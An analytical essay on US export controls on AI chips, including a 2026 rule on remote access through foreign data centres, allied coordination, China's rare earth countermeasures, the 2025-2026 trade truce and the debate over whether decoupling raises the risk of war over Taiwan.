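For nearly twenty years, US policy did not treat providing computing power over the internet as an export, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. The law controlled where chips went but mostly not who used them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, intending to train AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the finished models home. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls renting computing power "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy chips. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to chips directly. To become law, the bill also needs Senate approval and the president's signature.

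BIS acted without it, issuing a rule on 19 November 2026 that controls the sale of chips to data centres instead of the rental itself. According to Morrison Foerster, a seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence for an advanced AI chip if it knows that the chip will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. A company's nationality is that of its ultimate parent, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The rule treats companies from other countries under a US arms embargo in the same way.

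"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so a data centre can provide about 750 of them before its supplier needs a licence. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the licence requirement by splitting 10,000 chips among fourteen connected sites. The rule also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after receiving the chips.

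Another part of the rule requires a licence for any covered AI chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use it. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, though the exporter must report the shipment. A third part makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made at TSMC. TSMC made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei, and this part is presumably meant to prevent a repeat.

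Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect can arrive until 21 December. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", a threat that is much weaker against operators that don't want to buy more chips. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January.

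The first reports suggest a large effect. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz that Nvidia asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told buyers in the region that existing orders will not arrive. Banks have paused some loans, and some data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled. These reports cover barely two weeks, and a pause while lawyers read a new rule can look much like a lasting fall in trade. The first licensing decisions will be better evidence.

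Chinese labs can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China, as Nanos and colleagues point out. They may also train models at home on whatever chips they have and rent smaller amounts of computing power abroad to run them. But the loss should still hurt. In the podcast *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), The Information's Asia bureau chief explains why DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than they can spend on computing power.

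Closing the rental route could also push customers towards smugglers. Patel and colleagues add to the usual case for renting by arguing that the United States can monitor what Chinese labs do on rented chips and cut off their access. This is a good argument only if the labs would otherwise get smuggled chips rather than go without.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not be an enthusiastic enforcer either. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. McGuire told the *Wall Street Journal* that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". Commerce will now decide on the licences, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused it of blocking action on Megaspeed and chip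 exports for months.

### Why the allies decide the outcome for tools and memory

Washington can restrict where Nvidia sells its chips because Nvidia is an American company, but it needs other governments' cooperation to control chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Washington alone restricts a tool, a Japanese or Dutch company may make the sale instead. Two of the three main makers of HBM are South Korean, so a ban that covered only the third, Micron, would achieve almost nothing. The Japanese, Dutch and South Korean governments also have more to lose from such restrictions than Washington does.

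| | What China needs from it | What it could lose | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's printing machines, parts and repairs | Sales, and service contracts that ASML has already signed | Had its own controls, but faced no direct military threat from China |
| Japan | Tools, wafers and chemicals | Sales to its largest trading partner | Had its own controls but avoided naming China, and balked at controlling chemicals |
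| South Korea | HBM and other memory | Its largest export market and big memory factories in China | Firms followed US rules, but Seoul had passed none of its own |
| Taiwan | The most advanced processors | Its largest trading partner, and safety if China felt provoked | TSMC followed US rules and had a US waiver for its factory in China |

Taiwan is the most worried of the four about Chinese power, but it also has the most to fear from angering Beijing. Japan, which has a territorial dispute with China, is the next most worried. Trade with China gives all four a reason to resist controls. The chairman of SK Hynix said of giving up the Chinese market, "We won't be able to recover." CoCom's members fought over trade with the Soviet bloc even though it never made up more than about 10 per cent of their total trade.

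The United States can override an unwilling ally with the foreign direct product rule, but for chipmaking tools it has mostly just threatened to do so. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* notes that the December 2024 rules exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted matching controls. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch had agreed to restrict sales only "under significant duress". Rhodium Group, a research firm, described the October 2023 controls as a bet that allies who resisted would eventually align with US policy.

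Pressure can get allied governments to agree to controls more easily than it can get them to enforce those controls diligently. It also gives foreign toolmakers a reason to replace American parts, which would gradually weaken the rule. Separate negotiations also take time. The Dutch and Japanese controls came months after the American ones of October 2022, and Chinese factories stocked up on ASML's older machines in the meantime.

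An embargo is harder to keep up the more governments it needs and the longer it has to last. If five governments each have a 95 per cent chance of keeping to an embargo in any given year, the chance that all five do so is 77 per cent over one year but only 28 per cent over five. At the same rate, an embargo on EUV machines, which needs only Washington and The Hague, would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting five years. Real governments influence one another, so their decisions are not independent, but a control that depends on few suppliers is still easier to keep up.

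Policy reversals in Washington make controls harder to keep up. In 2025 the Trump administration restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip and American chip design software to China, then allowed both again within months, reportedly in return for Chinese minerals. It has since approved sales of the much better H200. A Dutch minister who has told ASML to give up Chinese orders for security reasons then has to explain why Nvidia can keep selling to China. CoCom had a similar problem. When Washington asked for more exceptions in the 1970s, the other members did too, and Toshiba broke the rules partly because French companies already had.

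Malaysia's experience may also discourage other governments. It adopted the permit rule that Washington wanted and intercepted a suspicious shipment. BIS still put Malaysia under the new licence requirement about three weeks after news of the seizure. American officials could fairly reply that the permits had not stopped the trade.

Some former officials and researchers want a new CoCom, in which the allies would agree on one control list and apply it at the same time. That would remove the delays that let China stockpile and make sudden American exceptions more awkward. Lind and Mastanduno oppose the idea because a formal body would force countries to choose sides in public, and South Korea might refuse to join. An informal agreement among the few governments that control EUV machines and HBM looks more achievable, but it would require Washington to stop trading away its controls.

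## Chinese retaliation and the risk of war

Chinese officials reject the claim that American export controls are about security. In November 2026, when Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In March 2023, Xi had similarly accused Western countries led by the United States of trying to contain, encircle and suppress China.

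Beijing has responded to the controls by pursuing self-reliance, a goal it had long before they were imposed. In 1986 the government started the 863 research programme to close the gap with foreign technology. Its 2006 science plan aimed to cut dependence on foreign technology to 30 per cent or less by 2020. Made in China 2025, the industrial plan of May 2015, set a target for Chinese firms to supply 40 per cent of basic components and materials by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. In April 2016 Xi called reliance on other countries' core technology China's greatest hidden danger. After the United States cut ZTE off from American suppliers two years later, he told Chinese scientists that the country could not get key technologies by asking, buying or begging.

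Xi has also wanted other countries to depend on China. In an April 2020 speech, he called for making global supply chains rely more on Chinese production, so that China could deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies and retaliate if they did. China accuses the United States of using a similar strategy. But the speech came a year after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List, so fear may have motivated Xi as much as ambition did.

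### China's countermeasures

China passed an export control law in 2020 and set up an "unreliable entity list" for foreign companies, but at first it rarely used either against American technology firms. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips. That August it began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in radar and infrared equipment. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, China banned sales of both metals to American buyers.

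China's most damaging step came in April 2025, when it responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets, engine coatings and electronics. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe.

A licence requirement lets Chinese officials choose which foreign companies to harm. Aaj News' *White House gets small rare earth win* (2026), a Reuters report, found that car and consumer electronics companies were getting their licences, while companies whose products might have military uses still faced delays. American industry was short of yttrium, which protects aircraft engine parts from heat, and scandium, which chipmakers use. In February 2025, China had also begun to require licences for exports of indium, which is used in optical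 parts for data centres. Over the next 14 months, its indium exports fell by about two-thirds worldwide and by 77 per cent to the United States. Beijing can also learn a good deal about foreign companies' customers and products from licence applications, much as Washington could watch international payments through SWIFT.

In late June 2026, after the Pentagon blacklisted dozens of Chinese companies, China added 10 American companies to its export control list and barred state bodies from buying from nearly 50, according to the Washington Examiner's *The missing half of Trump's AI strategy* (2026). Many American defence firms sell nothing to the Chinese government, so the purchasing ban is mostly symbolic for them. Export controls can hurt them much more by cutting off Chinese materials.

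Beijing has used its internet regulator to put pressure on Nvidia. In July 2025 the regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China. Nvidia denied the flaws existed. That September the regulator reportedly told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying another chip made for China. This pressure reduces Nvidia's sales, but it also leaves Chinese labs with worse chips, which Beijing seems willing to accept.

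### Autumn 2025

The US Entity List used to cover only the organisations it named, so a listed company could buy restricted goods through an unlisted subsidiary. On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to close this gap, automatically restricting any company in which listed organisations together owned at least half. If one listed firm owned 30 per cent of a company and another owned 25 per cent, sales to that company now needed the same licences as sales to its owners. The rule applied to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries, and most of it took effect immediately.

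China replied on 9 October, the first working day after a national holiday. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* (2025) counts seven major announcements that day. They added five more rare earths to the control list, along with equipment for processing them and some battery materials, and put 14 foreign organisations on the unreliable entity list. One was TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart and had found foreign parts in Huawei's chips.

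One of the announcements closely copied American law. The law firm Jones Day's briefing *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes it as China's version of the foreign direct product rule, with a 50 per cent ownership rule as well. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a foreign company would need Beijing's permission to export certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of their value. A $1,000 Japanese magnet containing $1 of Chinese dysprosium would therefore need a Chinese licence. The equivalent American threshold for most goods going to China is 25 per cent.

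China's commerce ministry defended the controls as normal international practice for dual-use goods, according to SMM's *The scope of rare earth items subject to this round of controls* (2025). Chinese officials also blamed Washington for adding new restrictions soon after trade talks in Madrid. The order of events supports their complaint, but Beijing had probably prepared the rules in advance and was waiting for an occasion, since ten days that included a long holiday is very little time to draft rules so detailed.

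On 10 October Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, starting on 1 November. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce instead. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year and lowered some tariffs. China suspended its October controls for a year and promised to buy American soybeans.

The truce mostly returned both sides to their September positions. American chip controls stayed in force, as did China's April licensing requirements for seven rare earths. China's claim over foreign-made goods, due to apply from 1 December, never took effect, but the threat helped get an American rule suspended. The threat was credible because the April requirements had already shown the effects of a shortage. Jeff Moon, a former American trade official quoted in JC Post's *Takeaways from Trump-Xi summit* (2026), says Trump stops bullying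 a country when he can no longer get away with it, and that this happened when China cut off critical minerals.

### Three summits in 2026

| Meeting | Main results | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Boards to discuss trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft, more farm trade | The truce after November, rare earth supplies |
| Washington, September | Two more months of truce, a channel for talks on AI safety | Tariffs, rare earths, technology restrictions |
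| Shenzhen, November | A plan to write an "action plan" for stable relations | The truce after 10 January, rare earths, chips |

American demands on rare earths weakened. After Busan, the White House said that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals. After the Beijing summit, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said only that China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages, and the Chinese commerce ministry's summary did not mention rare earths at all. *The Xi-Trump Summit* (Huld, 2026) cites the US trade representative as saying that the two governments did not discuss chip controls in Beijing.

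By November China was on course to meet its soybean pledge but had delivered only a fraction of the other farm purchases, and rare earth shipments were still far below their earlier level. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), another Reuters report, quotes Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, as saying that the Chinese "won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once". Shen's explanation makes sense, because American policy has changed several times in two years and a country that delivers everything at the start has nothing left to withhold if the policy changes again.

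On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension of its October 2025 export controls was due to lapse, China extended it, but only until 10 January 2027. A separate suspension, covering gallium and some other materials, runs until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures if Washington keeps its new rule on data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami this month.

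### Why rare earths are hard to replace

China does over 60 per cent of the world's rare earth mining and about 90 per cent of the refining, according to *Trump leaves Beijing with no rare earth deal confirmed* (2026), from the trade site Mining.com. A mine elsewhere does little to reduce dependence on China if its ore has to be processed there. Mountain Pass in California, the only large American rare earth mine, sent much of its output to China until April 2025.

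Ore contains many rare earths mixed together, and they are so chemically similar that ordinary methods barely separate them. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and stirs the solution with an oily liquid that absorbs one element slightly more readily than its neighbour. It then separates the two liquids and repeats the process. If each round improves the ratio of two elements by a factor of 1.5, an equal mixture ideally takes about 17 rounds to reach a ratio of 1,000 to 1 (1.5^17 is roughly 985). But a full plant has to separate a dozen or more elements without losing much of any, so it may need hundreds of tanks and staff with years of experience keeping them in balance. It also has to dispose of acidic and often radioactive waste.

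Chinese companies learned over decades to refine these metals cheaply, and Beijing restricts exports of the technology. One of the suspended October 2025 announcements would also bar Chinese citizens from helping foreign refineries or magnet makers without a licence, according to ChemRadar, a service that tracks chemical regulations. If experience matters as much in refining as it did in Apple's glass factories, that ban could slow competitors more than the controls on the metals.

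The rare earth market is small. The United States imported only about $170 million of rare earth compounds and metals in 2024, so few investors would build a refinery that a fall in Chinese prices could ruin. Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine after prices soared in 2010, and went bankrupt in 2015 after they collapsed. When the Pentagon invested in the mine's current owner, MP Materials, in July 2025, it therefore guaranteed a price of $110 a kilogram for the company's main product for ten years. If the market price is $60, the government pays the other $50.

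MP Materials plans to open a large magnet factory in 2028. Supplying dysprosium and the other heavy rare earths, which keep magnets working at high temperatures, will probably take longer. Lynas, an Australian company, began refining lighter rare earths in Malaysia in early 2013 but did not produce its first dysprosium there until May 2025. It could have moved faster if buyers had been willing to pay. With enough public money, the United States and its allies could probably cover their most urgent military needs within a few years, but replacing most of China's refining would probably take closer to ten.

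### What happened after 2010

China had already restricted rare earth exports once, in 2010, when it cut its export quota by about 40 per cent, from some 50,000 tonnes to 30,000. Prices rose many times over. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, used a language model to identify patents related to rare earths and combined these with data on trade and productivity. They found that industries outside China that relied heavily on rare earths produced a surge of new inventions after the cut, and that their exports rose.

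The result is surprising because a shortage of an input normally shrinks the industries that use it. The paper's explanation is that companies had few good substitutes for rare earths, so they had a strong incentive to use them more efficiently. A motor maker that cannot do without dysprosium, for example, would benefit greatly from designing a magnet that needs half as much. Many of these industries, such as electronics, were also growing for other reasons, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

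The quotas also brought in new suppliers. China mined about 97 per cent of the world's rare earths in 2010, and its share has since fallen by roughly a third, but it still does around 90 per cent of the refining. The quotas weakened China's hold on mining, which other countries could easily enter, much more than its hold on refining, which is harder. But the pressure to find other suppliers did not last long. China lost a WTO case in 2014 and dropped the quotas the next year, and cheap Chinese supplies then removed much of the reason to build refineries elsewhere.

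Chip controls are likely to follow a similar pattern, with Chinese companies replacing the simpler tools and parts first. A government that controls a chokepoint can slow the replacement by selling cheaply again, as China did after 2015 and as Huang wants the United States to do with AI chips. But buyers who have been cut off once may not go back. The truce suspended China's October 2025 controls before most of them had done any damage, but Western governments kept paying for new mines and magnet factories.

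China and the United States can each now hurt the other by restricting exports, but doing so pushes the other to build its own supply. Neither knows which will lose its leverage faster. China's restrictions on rare earths may be more powerful in a short confrontation, because a car factory that runs out of magnets stops within weeks, while a Chinese lab that cannot buy new chips can keep using the ones it has. American restrictions on chip technology may be more powerful in a long one, because China probably needs longer to build an EUV machine than the United States needs to build rare earth refineries. The chemistry of refining is well known, whereas an EUV machine needs parts from thousands of specialised suppliers.

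### Trade and the risk of war

Liberal thinkers have long argued that trade discourages war because fighting a trading partner is expensive. *Triangulating Peace* (2001), by the political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal, found that pairs of countries that traded more had fewer military disputes. On this view, decoupling is dangerous because it removes a reason to avoid war.

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Dale Copeland of the University of Virginia argues that current trade affects the risk of war less than the trade a government expects in the future. Suppose a country gains 100 a year from trade, and a war would cost it 600 but secure supplies worth 60 a year. Over twenty years, peace is worth 2,000 and war is worth 600 after its cost, so the country keeps the peace. If its leaders come to expect that trade will shrink to 20 a year, peace is worth 400 and war looks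 better, even though current trade has not changed.

Copeland's best-known example is Japan, which got most of its oil from the United States. Washington froze Japanese assets in July 1941, which soon cut off the oil, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. The embargo clearly affected the timing of the attack. But Japan had been at war in China since 1937, and the United States acted because Japan was expanding further. The embargo was therefore a result of the conflict as well as a cause.

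A third group of scholars thinks dependence creates conflict. The economist Albert Hirschman showed in 1945 how Nazi Germany gained influence over its smaller neighbours by buying so much of what they exported that they became far more dependent on Germany than it was on them. Realists add that a country that depends on others for something vital may try to seize it. In this view, reducing dependence makes war less likely, at least once the change is complete. The transition could be more dangerous, because a country might act while it still has an advantage.

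The statistical evidence cannot settle whether trade prevents war. Countries that expect to fight may stop trading beforehand, which makes it look as though trade had kept the peace. Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny tried to separate the two effects in 2004 and found that conflict reduced trade, but trade did not reduce conflict. Russett, Oneal and Håvard Hegre replied in 2010 with a different model in which each reduced the other. Most of the disputes in such studies are small and between minor powers. There has been no war between two large nuclear powers, so any estimate of the risk between China and the United States depends heavily on analogy.

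### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan makes about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but does not promise to defend it.

Many Taiwanese call the chip industry a "silicon shield". A war would probably stop the factories, and Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that it would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of yearly global output. The estimate is very rough, but China's loss would be enormous under any plausible assumptions. An invader would also gain little by capturing the factories. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them "not operable", because they need constant help and supplies from Europe, Japan and the United States.

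Chip controls weaken this shield somewhat. China can no longer legally buy TSMC's best AI processors, so it has less to lose if production stops. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, argued in 2025 that the controls could even give Beijing a reason to want the factories gone. Losing them would shrink Nvidia's lead over Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's output this year will have about 26 times the computing power of Huawei's, and nearly all of Nvidia's output depends on TSMC. If a war cut Nvidia's output by 90 per cent and left Huawei's unchanged, the ratio would fall to less than three. Huawei's output would probably fall too, since a war would probably cut off the foreign parts and chemicals that Chinese factories still use.

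That is a reason to take Copeland seriously, but it is weak evidence that China would go to war over chips. Beijing claimed Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry, and the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s and 1995–96 had nothing to do with semiconductors. China's leaders are far more likely to base their decision on Taiwan's politics, the military balance and whether they expect the United States to fight.

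Moving chip production to the United States would make America less vulnerable to a war or blockade. Some Taiwanese worry that it would also give Washington less reason to defend them. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, though most of its capacity will stay in Taiwan for years.

China could also use its minerals to weaken foreign support for Taiwan without fighting. After the Beijing summit, Trump paused a $14 billion arms sale to the island. In Shenzhen, Xi urged him to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan. No public evidence connects the pause to rare earths, and Trump has other reasons to want good relations with Xi. The link between Taiwan and trade restrictions is clearer in Japan's case. Its prime minister said in November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, and in January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military.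 Japan's imports of dysprosium materials fell by 82 per cent in the first half of the year, according to a headline in Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). The pressure has hurt Japan but has not yet obviously changed its position on Taiwan.

The comparison with Japan in 1941 also depends on how much AI matters. The oil embargo would have left Japan's navy unable to sail within about two years. China can keep its economy and armed forces running without Nvidia's newest chips, so the controls should look much less threatening. But if Amodei is right that advanced AI could bring military dominance within a few years, and Chinese leaders come to agree, losing access to chips could look just as serious. The strongest argument for the controls is therefore also the strongest reason to fear that they could provoke a war. Xi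 told Trump in September that competition should be "a race of catching up with one another", which suggests he does not think one side is about to win permanently, although he was unlikely to say anything else on a state visit.
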